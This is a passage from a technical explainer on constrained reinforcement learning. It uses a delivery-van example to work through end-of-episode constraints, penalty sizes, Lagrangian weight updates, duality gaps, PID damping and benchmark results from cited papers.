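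### Putting the history into the state

The methods above assume that the cost of a step depends only on the current state and action, but a verdict at the end usually depends on the whole trajectory. On a longer round, a van that was late at its second stop may later be at the same place and time, with the same customers waiting, as a van that was never late. The cost of the last step is 1 for the van that was late and 0 for the other, so it is not a function of the state.

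The solution is to add the information needed for the final check to the state. For the van, one extra bit is enough. It starts at "on time" and switches permanently to "late" at the first missed deadline. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) deals with a similar requirement, that a system satisfy its safety condition at every step of a run with at least a given probability. This requirement depends on the full trajectory, and the paper turns it into an ordinary CMDP with a larger state. If the cost is a total, the state needs the amount accumulated so far or, equivalently, the amount left before the limit.

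*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows why a policy needs access to the remaining budget. In its example, a program can go left, which earns a reward but causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. It may suffer at most Δ units of damage. The best plan is to go left Δ times and then right, but a policy based only on the current position can't track how many times it has gone left. If it goes left with any positive probability, it will sometimes exceed the limit, so its only safe choice is to go right immediately. Once the state includes the remaining budget, an ordinary policy can follow the best plan by going left while some budget remains and right when none is left.

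They then compute, for each state and action, the smallest remaining budget with which the action can still be safe. They assume the worst possible next state and the best action from there, and repeat the calculation until the numbers stop changing. A policy is safe exactly when it never chooses an action that needs more budget than is left. For a van with no tolerance for lateness, going from A to C needs a budget of 1 and the van has 0, so a safe policy never makes that trip. This rule is the same as the exact mask, and computing it still requires working through every state.

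The extra information does not reveal a violation before it happens. After the van has gone from A to C, the added bit still reads "on time", although no remaining route can satisfy the constraint. The bit only records what has happened so far, so the policy still has to learn which moves lead to a violation.

Adding history also makes the state space larger. A damage budget of Δ multiplies the number of states by Δ + 1, and each additional budget multiplies it again. If the costs are not whole numbers, nearly every trajectory may have a different total. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, handle this by rounding the starting budget down and each cost up, so that any error is on the side of caution. They then calculate the probability of exceeding the budget from each combination of state, remaining budget and time. Because of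 the rounding, some acceptable policies fail the test, especially those whose total costs often end up just below the limit.

How the designer uses the extra information also matters. Jiang and colleagues use the running total to charge only the episodes that exceed the budget. Sauté RL, another method of this type, changes the reward depending on how much budget is left. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises Sauté RL for treating all violations as equally bad, which can leave the program with little guidance on how to improve. Some verdicts have no known short summary. If a person judges a whole drive, the only state sure to contain enough information is the complete recording.

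For an expectation constraint, knowing how much of the budget has been used is not enough, because the average also depends on what happens in all the other possible continuations. In McMahan's 2025 paper, the policy therefore assigns a budget to each possible next state. Suppose a road is blocked on 10% of days and the failure budget is 0.1. The policy can assign a budget of 1 to days when the road is blocked and 0 to the rest, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. It may then be late whenever the road is blocked, but must be on time on every other day.

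### Discounting a cost that comes at the end

The standard definition of a CMDP discounts costs as well as rewards, which can make a constraint on a terminal cost almost meaningless. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. If a policy fails at that step in every episode, its expected discounted cost is still within a budget of 0.01, which the designer meant as a failure rate of 1%. The same is true for failures at any step after about 458. In the hybrid car's drive of 3,605 steps, a terminal cost of 1 would count as roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

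For the delivery van the effect is negligible, because the last of its four trips would still count at 97% of full weight. The problem grows with the length of the episode, and the error can only make a policy look safer than it is. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) points out that the discounted risk is never higher than the true risk and that it gives more weight to errors in the near future. A policy can even lower its discounted cost by delaying a failure it could have avoided.

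Designers sometimes convert the budget to allow for discounting. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses the formula

d = f × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

where f is the permitted number of violations per step and N is the length of the episode. If violations are permitted on 10% of steps and γ is 0.99, the discounted budget for a long episode is about 10. The formula assumes that violations are spread evenly over the episode, and a terminal cost is as far from that as possible. Suppose the designer wants at most one failure in 100 episodes of 500 steps, which is 0.00002 per step. The formula gives a budget of about 0.002, and a policy whose failures all come at step 500 can meet it while failing in 30% of episodes.

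If every episode has the same length, multiplying the budget by the same discount as the cost corrects the error, so 0.01 becomes 0.000066. If lengths vary, it is safer not to discount the cost at all, which is possible whenever episodes end. With a terminal cost, only the undiscounted total is the failure rate. However, the 2011 paper warns that its learning algorithm may oscillate if the reward and cost have different discount factors. It suggests learning with the discounted risk while keeping a separate estimate of the undiscounted risk to check against the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* likewise trains its value functions, which predict future reward and cost, on discounted totals but evaluates the finished policies on undiscounted ones.

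## How large must a fixed penalty be?

The simplest way to handle a constraint that can only be checked at the end is to subtract a fixed penalty from the return of every infeasible episode and train as usual. With a penalty of 2, the late order A-C-B scores −6 and still beats the −7 of A-B-C, so the delivery van would always be late. The penalty has to exceed 3, the value at which the two orders tie.

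The 3 is the fuel that the best late order saves over the best feasible one. Calculating it requires knowing both orders, and a designer who knows the best feasible order has no reason to train a policy. A designer can instead find a safe charge from the range of the rewards alone. Each of the van's four trips burns between 1 and 4 units, so two rounds differ by at most 4 × 3 = 12, and any charge above 12 is guaranteed to work if a feasible order exists. This bound is four times the charge the van needs. With 50 customers and the same range, it would be 51 × 3 = 153.

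A penalty proportional to lateness also has a threshold, which is higher when a smaller violation saves the same amount of fuel. The order A-C-B saves 3 units of fuel by being 1 unit late, so the penalty weight must exceed 3 per unit of lateness. If the same order were only 0.1 units late, the weight would have to exceed 30.

### Mistakes that take a long time to show

Thomas and colleagues derive a bound for tasks without randomness in which a violation traps the program in a state that pays −C at every later step. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and H is the longest possible delay between an irrecoverable step and the violation it leads to. After such a step, the program can at best collect r_max for H steps and then −C for ever. With discounting, this adds up to

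[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A program that stays safe collects at least r_min at every step, or r_min/(1 − γ) in total. Staying safe is certain to be better if this second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if mistakes show within 10 steps, 6.5 if they can take 200 steps to show, and 151 if they can take 500. A penalty applied only once, at the moment of the violation, would have to be 100 times as large, because C recurs at every step. If a mistake at the start of the hybrid car's drive could stay hidden for all 3,605 steps, C would have to exceed about 5 × 10¹⁵.

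Most of this growth comes from discounting. In an episode with a fixed length of N steps and no discounting, a single penalty above N × (r_max − r_min) is enough, by the same reasoning that gave 12 for the van. With 500 steps and a reward range of 1, this threshold is 500, compared with about 15,100 under discounting.

The smallest sufficient penalty can itself grow exponentially, so the growth isn't just the result of a loose proof. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this penalty can be calculated exactly. A robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but if it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls. It receives the penalty when it hits the floor. Suppose that crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and that rewards lose about 63% of their weight with each unit. The penalty must then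 exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and 295 if it takes 5.

They advise penalising the earliest sign that an episode will fail. For the van, this would mean penalising the trip from A to C instead of the late arrival at B. To do this, the designer would need to know that the trip leads to a dead end, which is the same knowledge that an exact mask requires.

### When actions have random results

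Randomness can raise the threshold further. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that keeps the policy safe whatever the task rewards are, within a known range. For violations that end the episode, they arrive at

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

where D is the longest time that an episode can be expected to last. K, the "controllability", measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending. It is 1 in a task without randomness, so for the van the formula gives 3 × 4 / 1 = 12 again. If K were 0.1, it would give 120. When actions have little influence on the outcome, a careful policy avoids only a few failures, and the charge for each one has to be large to make the care worthwhile.

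Calculating D and K requires evaluating every policy, so the paper's program estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest returns it has predicted so far. In a small grid with a lava square, the estimated penalty rose as the agent's moves became more random. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode, the method failed far less often than an ordinary algorithm and two constrained ones, but its returns were lower.

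Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to random outcomes. Let p be the highest risk of failure that still counts as safe, and let q be the lowest probability that a bad action leads to failure within H steps. Their bound exists only if qγᴴ is greater than p, so bad actions must be clearly riskier than good ones. With p = 0.05, q = 0.5 and H = 10, C must exceed about 1.4, compared with 0.11 when nothing is random.

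### Larger penalties and the best policy

The threshold is hard to find, but in theory an enormous penalty works without finding it. Massiani and colleagues prove that at some finite penalty, and at every larger one, every optimal policy is both safe and as good as any safe policy can be. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so a larger penalty doesn't lower its score. For example, A-B-C scores −7 whether the penalty for lateness is 4 or 4,000, while the late orders score lower as the penalty rises.

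For the theorem to apply, the task must have no randomness, and the episode must start in a state from which success is still possible. There must also be a limit on how long a doomed episode can continue before it fails. The constraint must forbid failure completely, and training must find the exact optimum. The van's round meets all of these conditions except possibly the last.

The penalty needed also depends on the reward function. One of the paper's examples is a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for sitting still at the target height, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns a reward of 1 whenever it is near that height, at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect rewards on its way to a crash. A third version subtracts reward for high speed and for using the thruster. It needs a penalty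 of 136, because staying safe can mean losing reward repeatedly, and a crash stops those losses. These figures are high partly because the example uses a discount factor of only 0.6.

### Policies that keep some randomness

Many training methods give the policy a bonus for staying random, so that it keeps trying different actions. The bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a temperature α. With this bonus, the best policy gives every available action some probability, including those that lead to failure. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, but a large enough penalty can bring the probability of each unsafe action below any level the designer chooses.

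For the van, once it has reached A, the probability of going to C is

1 / (1 + e^((p − 3)/α))

where p is now the charge for a late round. At a temperature of 1, a charge of 3 gives a probability of 50%, a charge of 4 gives 27% and a charge of 10 gives 0.09%. Doubling the temperature raises the last figure to 2.9%, and the charge would have to rise to 17 to bring it back down. So the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

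After training, the designer can also remove the policy's randomness by making it always take the most probable action. The 2025 paper proves that this version of the policy is completely safe when the penalty is above some finite value. For the van, any penalty above 3 is then enough again.

### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong default for a requirement. Their simplest example is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit, say 0.5. As *x* increases, cos *x* falls and sin *x* rises, so the best permitted point is *x* = π/6, where sin *x* equals 0.5 and cos *x* is about 0.87.

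With a fixed weight *c*, the designer would minimise cos *x* + *c* sin *x* instead. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which respects the limit but gives the largest cosine in the range. At *c* = 1 the two ends tie with a total of 1, while π/6 gives 1.37, so no weight makes π/6 the minimum. A fixed weight works slightly better for the van with a failure budget of 10%, because at a charge of exactly 3 the policy that the dispatcher wants ties for best.

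Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. Of those six, the classifier closest to the target was 74% accurate, whereas a method that adjusts the weight during training met the target with 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

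A weight that suits one task may not suit the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports testing fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest weight that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. Finding a weight by trial and error is even harder when a program has to learn from recorded data alone, because the designer can't run each candidate policy to see what it does. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this objection, and in its drone experiment the policy violated the cost limit when the fixed weight was small, while large weights reduced reward.

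A fixed weight also gives no threshold that anyone could check. A dispatcher who knows only that the van's penalty is 2 for each late round can't tell that every round will be late.

### Charging only for the excess

All this may seem to contradict the theorem in *Safe Value Functions*, but the two papers are about different charges. Ramirez and colleagues criticise a charge on the whole cost, including the part that the constraint allows. In the cosine example, the weighted sum penalises every increase in sin *x*, even below 0.5. The designer could charge only for the excess by minimising

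cos *x* + *c* × max(sin *x* − 0.5, 0)

At π/6 the penalty is zero and the total is 0.87. At π/2 the cosine is zero and the total is 0.5*c*. Any weight *c* above about 1.73 makes the second total larger and so gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

If the constraint allows no cost at all, the excess is the whole cost and the distinction disappears. This is the case that the theorem covers, and it is the van's case when no late round is acceptable. With a budget of 10%, the distinction matters. Let *q* be the share of late rounds. A charge on every late round leads to a *q* of 0 or 1, except for the tie at 3. A charge on the excess gives a score of

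−7 + 3*q* − λ × max(*q* − 0.1, 0)

which is highest at *q* = 0.1 for any λ above 3. The drawback is that *q* belongs to the policy as a whole. The training program has to estimate the failure rate over many rounds before it can tell whether to charge anything, so the designer can't simply build this charge into the reward for a round.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) train language models with a penalty of this form in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, applying it only when the average harmfulness of the answers exceeds a limit. They prove that the excess is at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. For the van, this rule requires a weight of 7/0.01 = 700 to keep the excess to at most 0.01, although any weight above 3 removes the excess completely. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight.

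The shape of the penalty also matters. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties such as the square of the excess generally reproduce the constrained problem exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. A squared penalty rises very slowly just above the limit, so it barely discourages small violations. In the cosine example, a squared penalty leaves sin *x* at about 0.531 with a weight of 10 and about 0.503 with a weight of 100. The same would happen with a penalty on the square of the van's lateness, if the van could be late by any small amount. A flat penalty for each infeasible episode avoids this problem because it applies in full as soon as the episode breaks the constraint.

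### Why too large a penalty slows training

A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, but a policy in training fails often. Suppose it has learned to be late in only one round out of 100. With a penalty of 1,000, these failures give the return a standard deviation of about 100, and measuring the average return to within 1 unit of fuel (one standard error) takes nearly 10,000 rounds. With a penalty of 4, the failures contribute a standard deviation of only 0.4. The same noise makes it harder for a policy gradient method to distinguish a good feasible route from a slightly better one. *CSPO* also warns that large weights can increase the variance of the gradient and make the policy too cautious. In extreme cases, an agent may learn to do nothing.

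A charge barely above the threshold also causes difficulties. If the van picks orders at random and the charge is 4, the average score is about −9.3. A-C-B scores −8, which is above average, so the early updates make this late order more likely, though they favor A-B-C more. The policy has to unlearn A-C-B later, once its average score has improved.

In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) tested penalties on both sides of a calculated threshold. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks as quickly as possible without colliding, and they earned 10 for success. A collision penalty of 12.5, just above the threshold, worked best overall. A penalty of 1.25 led to more collisions. With a penalty of 125, the agents avoided collisions but failed to cover the landmarks more often and took longer, even though in theory this penalty leaves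 the best policy unchanged. The comparison used only three random seeds, but its results are consistent with the other experiments. Larger penalties slowed learning in the lava grid, and Thomas and colleagues found that a larger C reduced violations but slowed the growth in reward.

The proof in *Safe Value Functions* treats the value of each state as a separate number, so a huge penalty on doomed states does not change the values of safe states. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so a very low value for doomed states can distort its estimates for safe states nearby. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a network estimates the values. They expect that the best penalty in practice is the smallest one that ensures safety.

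Ni and colleagues calculate such a penalty from the shortest time in which the agents could cover the landmarks if collisions didn't matter, which they measure by training without the collision rule. They then tighten the rule in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's policy. The designer of the van's policy could begin in a similar way by training on fuel alone, which would show that a round can use as little as 4 units. Given any feasible order, a penalty slightly larger than the fuel it burns beyond those 4 units is then certain to work. But for a large problem, finding a feasible order may be the hardest part.

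## Can the penalty weight be learned during training?

Instead of fixing the penalty weight in advance, a designer can let the training program adjust it. The usual way to do this is the Lagrangian method. The program trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, runs the policy to measure its violation rate, and then updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(violation − d))

λ rises when the violation rate is above the budget d and falls when it is below. The step size η sets how fast λ changes, and the maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward violations. A fixed penalty is the special case where η is zero.

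The designer still has to choose the step size η, but a poor choice does less harm than a poor fixed weight. In their classifier experiment, Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 numbers as fixed weights, and each one either missed the 70% minimum or exceeded it and lowered accuracy. When they used the same numbers as step sizes, 15 worked. The five smallest failed because λ grew too slowly to reach the right value before training ended. Updating λ made training about 5% slower.

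### The van with a learned weight

Suppose a late round costs 1, the budget is 0.1, η is 1 and λ starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the program finds the best policy for the current λ in each iteration. The van is then always late when λ is below 3 and always on time when λ is above 3.

| Iteration | λ | Order | Violation rate | Change in λ per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
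| 1 to 4 | 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 | A-C-B | 1 | +0.9 |
| 5 to 11 | 3.6 down to 3.0 | A-B-C | 0 | −0.1 |
| 12 | 2.9 | A-C-B | 1 | +0.9 |
| 13 to 21 | 3.8 down to 3.0 | A-B-C | 0 | −0.1 |

From iteration 12 on, the pattern repeats every ten iterations. The two orders tie when λ is exactly 3. In the table, the program breaks the tie by picking A-B-C, but the cycle would still last ten iterations if it picked A-C-B.

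With these settings, λ is the sum of past differences between the violation rate and the budget. After K iterations the average violation rate is therefore 0.1 + λ/K, which approaches the budget because λ stays below 4. The van is late in 13 of the first 100 iterations and 103 of the first 1,000. Its mean fuel approaches 6.7, the lowest possible with this budget.

However, no single iteration produces the 90/10 policy that the dispatcher wants, because each policy is late either every time or never. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary point has about a one in ten chance of deploying a van that is always late.

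Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If some policy stays strictly within every budget, then continuing the updates indefinitely meets the budgets on average and brings the average return within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible difference between the cost and the budget. For the van, B is 0.9, so the bound is about 0.4 units of fuel when η is 1 and 0.04 when η is 0.1. The theorem covers average behaviour over the whole run, not the policy at any particular iteration.

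### The duality gap

For a given λ, let g(λ) be the highest value that any policy can reach for

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

A policy that meets the budget has E[C] − d at or below zero, so the second term never lowers its score. Its average return therefore can't exceed g(λ), which makes g(λ) an upper limit on the constrained optimum for every λ. For the van, A-B-C scores −7 + 0.1λ and A-C-B scores −4 − 0.9λ, and g(λ) is the larger of the two. The limit is −4.9 at λ = 1 and −6.5 at λ = 5. It is lowest at λ = 3, where it equals −6.7, the return of the 90/10 policy. The difference between the lowest upper limit and the constrained optimum is the duality gap, which is zero here.

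The update moves λ downhill on this curve, since the slope of g is the budget minus the violation rate. The slope is −0.9 when λ is below 3 and +0.1 when it is above 3, so λ rises quickly and falls slowly.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for any CMDP with bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because the problem is non-convex in the policy's probabilities, and non-convex problems often have a gap.

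The proof uses how the best return changes with the budget. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets gives a third policy, whose return and cost are the averages of theirs. The best return for a budget halfway between is therefore at least the average of the other two returns. Together with Slater's condition, this rules out a duality gap. For the van, the best return with budget d is −7 + 3d. The slope of 3 is the optimal multiplier, so raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 saves 0.03 units of fuel.

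The theorem requires policies that can choose at random. If the van cannot randomise, its best return within the budget is −7 and the gap is 0.3. A neural network may also be unable to represent the best policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, so a γ of 0.99 can multiply the approximation error by 100. They also note that many networks in use output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, which may not be flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

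Even with a zero gap, knowing the optimal λ does not identify the right policy, because at λ = 3 every mixture of A-B-C and A-C-B ties. The best constrained policy is always among the tied policies, but the program may return any of them. One solution is to save the policy from every iteration and pick one at random before each round, which gives the 90/10 mixture for the van. For a large neural network, this means storing thousands of copies. Averaging the copies' parameters is not a substitute, because it doesn't average their action probabilities.

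### Why the weight oscillates

In practice, the program changes the policy only slightly between updates of λ, so the policy lags behind. λ rises as long as violations exceed the budget and therefore peaks just as the violation rate falls back to the budget. The high λ then pushes violations well below the budget, λ falls too far, and violations rise above the budget again.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identify this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The ordinary update is an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. In most of their simulated robot tasks, costs either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly.

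Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' experiment with the robot that divides its time between two regions and a base shows how long the lag can be. The robot should change its behaviour when a multiplier passes 1. In one run with gradual training, the multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 episodes, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during this lag, which made the temporary violations larger.

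A larger η makes λ respond faster. Stooke and colleagues found that raising η reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. A small η makes λ respond slowly, so many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, which can cause the same delay.

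The right η also depends on the units of the reward. If the dispatcher measured fuel in tenths of a unit, the van's threshold would be 30 instead of 3, and λ would need 34 updates instead of 4 to pass it. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. Learning then looked nearly the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

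### Damping the oscillations

Their main remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the violation rate minus the budget, and I is the running total of Δ, which is not allowed to fall below zero. ∂ is the increase in violations since the last iteration, or zero if they fell. K_P, K_I and K_D are settings, and the ordinary method sets K_P and K_D to zero. Suppose the van has I = 3.2, K_I = 1, K_P = 2 and K_D = 0. At a violation rate of 0.6, λ is 3.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.2. When the rate falls to 0.1, the extra 1.0 disappears immediately instead of shrinking over ten iterations. The derivative term raises λ as soon as violations start to increase, even while they are still within the budget.

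In the robot tasks, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping returns high, and it worked over a wide range of values for K_I. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot in a task with a four-legged robot.

Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, subtracts a quadratic term (ρ/2)(E[C] − d)² as well as the usual penalty. If *q* is the share of late rounds and λ is 3, the van's score becomes

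−7 + 3*q* − 3(*q* − 0.1) − (ρ/2)(*q* − 0.1)² = −6.7 − (ρ/2)(*q* − 0.1)²

which is highest at *q* = 0.1, so the tie is gone. A squared penalty alone leaves a small violation, but here λ already offsets the fuel saved by late rounds. As with a penalty on the excess, the program has to estimate *q* from many rounds.

Ramirez and colleagues treat the quadratic term and the proportional controller as equivalent remedies. In their example of minimising cos *x* with a limit on sin *x*, the ordinary updates never converge, but adding enough damping makes them converge to the correct point at every limit tested. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a quadratic term in a harder setting, where each state has its own multiplier and a neural network predicts the multipliers.

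Randomness in the policy can also have a damping effect. Suppose the van always starts with A and training includes an entropy bonus with a temperature of 0.1. As λ rises, the probability of going to C falls smoothly instead of jumping from 1 to 0. It reaches 0.1 when λ is about 3.22, and with η = 1 the updates settle there, so a single policy meets the budget.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that PID updates still oscillated in their more complex tasks despite the damping. With a simulated humanoid and a cost limit of 25, the PID method's cost averaged 36.5, with a standard deviation of 50. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports less oscillation with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, though only in simulation.

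### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching between policies. They add λ as an input to the policy and train the policy on many values of λ, so that it learns the best behaviour for each. The updates to λ continue after training, while the system is in use.

For the van, the policy would learn to drive A-C-B when λ is below 3 and A-B-C when it is above. In use, each late round would add 0.9 to λ and each on-time round would subtract 0.1. After the first few rounds, every tenth round would be late, which meets the budget without random choices. In a test that required monitoring four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs met every requirement. The method needs a long series of episodes and a verdict on each one, so it can't help with a task that happens only once.

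*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also updates λ during use, with a fixed upper limit. On its training tasks, λ peaked on average at 25% to 46% of that limit and then declined slowly. The peak came within three episodes in four of the five tasks and around the tenth episode in the other.

The guarantee still concerns a long-run average. *Saute RL* (2022) says it is unclear whether Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' algorithm trains a policy that almost surely satisfies the constraint. In its ideal form, *Saute RL*'s own method gives a reward of minus infinity once the budget runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks the cumulative cost in the state but bounds the change in reward, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and constraint violations.

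### Trust regions and penalties

Joshua Achiam and three co-authors introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. Each update searches the policies close to the current one, known as the trust region, for the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget. The search is limited to this region because the estimates of reward and cost are reliable only there. CPO does not carry a multiplier over from one iteration to the next.

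There may be no such policy. A van that picks orders at random is late in 83% of rounds, and no small change brings that down to 10%. CPO then needs a separate recovery rule to reduce the share of late rounds first. CPO is also more complicated to run than the Lagrangian method. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on simulated robots in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better.

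Sun and colleagues' method, FCPO, keeps the trust region but replaces the strict limit with a penalty on the predicted excess, so every update has a solution even when the current policy is far over budget. The penalty weight must be at least as large as the optimal multiplier, which is 3 for the van. Sun and colleagues got similar results with weights from 5 to 40. FCPO also adjusts multipliers within each update, and Sun and colleagues point out that the resulting formula acts like a PID controller.

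They compared five algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. Average cost was below the limit in six tasks for FCPO, four for CPO and three for each of the other algorithms. On a swimming task, FCPO earned a reward of 147, while no other method earned more than 45. The policies were trained with a single random seed, and some episodes had much higher costs than the average. In one task, FCPO's mean cost was 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23.2.

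### Results on planning and scheduling

Robot tasks like these usually assign costs to touching hazards or moving too fast. Planning problems are closer to the delivery example, because an early decision can make later requirements impossible to meet. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) introduces nine planning tasks and tests five constrained algorithms on them. It also solves the tasks with conventional optimisation software that enforces every constraint, so the best possible reward is known.

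The table shows their results for TRPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks. This algorithm combines a trust region with a learned multiplier and was one of the two best overall. Each number is an average over ten episodes.

| Task | Best possible reward | Reward achieved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a power grid | −267.7 | −352 | 0 |
| Managing inventory | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 |
| Scheduling compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273 | 19.85 |
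| Switching power plants on and off | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9.19 |
| Operating grid batteries | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 |
| Blending materials | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 |
| Scheduling production (resource-task version) | 364 | −12 | 71 |
| Scheduling production (state-task version) | 364 | −11 | 71 |

Ramanujam and colleagues count the first four tasks as reasonably solved, meaning that at least one algorithm came within 35% of the best reward with few constraint violations. In the last three, every algorithm earned almost nothing or lost money while still breaking constraints. They suggest that the two production tasks are hard because they mix whole-number decisions with constraints that link many time steps, and that blending is hard because the irregular shape of the set of allowed actions makes steady improvement difficult. They didn't test either explanation separately.

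A high reward can be misleading in these tasks. On the power grid, an algorithm called DDPG-Lagrangian earned −19, far better than −267.7, the best possible reward within the constraints. It did this by breaking the constraints, as the van does on route A-C-B, and incurred a cost of 689,140.

The tasks are also easier in some ways than one whose constraints can only be checked at the end. They give a cost at each step, and in several of them the simulator corrects illegal actions before carrying them out. In production scheduling, for example, it reduces a batch that would use more material than is available. The algorithms did poorly on that task even with this correction.

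### A zero budget and a verdict at the end

If the dispatcher accepts no late rounds, d is zero and the update adds η times the violation rate. That rate is never negative, so λ can only rise or stay the same. With exact best responses, λ goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and perhaps 4, and stops once the van is always on time, so the update finds a sufficient penalty without anyone calculating it.

A policy that keeps some randomness always fails occasionally, so λ never stops growing. With an entropy temperature of 1 and η = 1, λ reaches about 10 after 1,000 iterations, when the van is still late about once in 1,000 rounds. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the constraint can't be satisfied. This sign is less useful with a zero budget, because λ also keeps growing when the constraint can be satisfied but the policy is slightly random.

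A zero budget also removes an assumption behind much of the theory. If costs can't be negative, no policy can have an average cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) uses the condition to show that

λ* ≤ (best return − return of a policy with slack) / slack

where λ* is the optimal multiplier and slack is the amount by which a policy's cost is below the budget. With a budget of 0.1, A-B-C has a slack of 0.1 and the formula gives (−6.7 + 7)/0.1 = 3. With a budget of zero there is no slack to divide by. The van still has a zero duality gap, but every λ from 3 upwards is optimal.

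The same problem rules out training with a safety margin. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) trains against a stricter budget to avoid exceeding the original one. A dispatcher who allows 10% of rounds to be late could aim for 8%, but a dispatcher who allows no late rounds can't set a stricter target.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term of a PID controller usually grows quickly if the constraint is very tight and the first policies are unsafe. It replaces the running total with a weighted average in which old violations count for less over time. With a zero budget, though, the average would shrink towards zero while the van was on time, and once λ fell below 3, the van would be late again.

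A small positive budget, such as 0.01, restores the slack but is hard to measure from yes-or-no verdicts. If the true failure rate is exactly 1% and the program checks 20 episodes per update, 82% of batches contain no failures and lower λ by 0.01η. The others raise it by at least 0.04η. λ therefore keeps moving even when the policy is exactly on budget. Some versions use even less data per update, such as the algorithm in Poupart's *Lecture 10* (2025), which changes λ after every episode.

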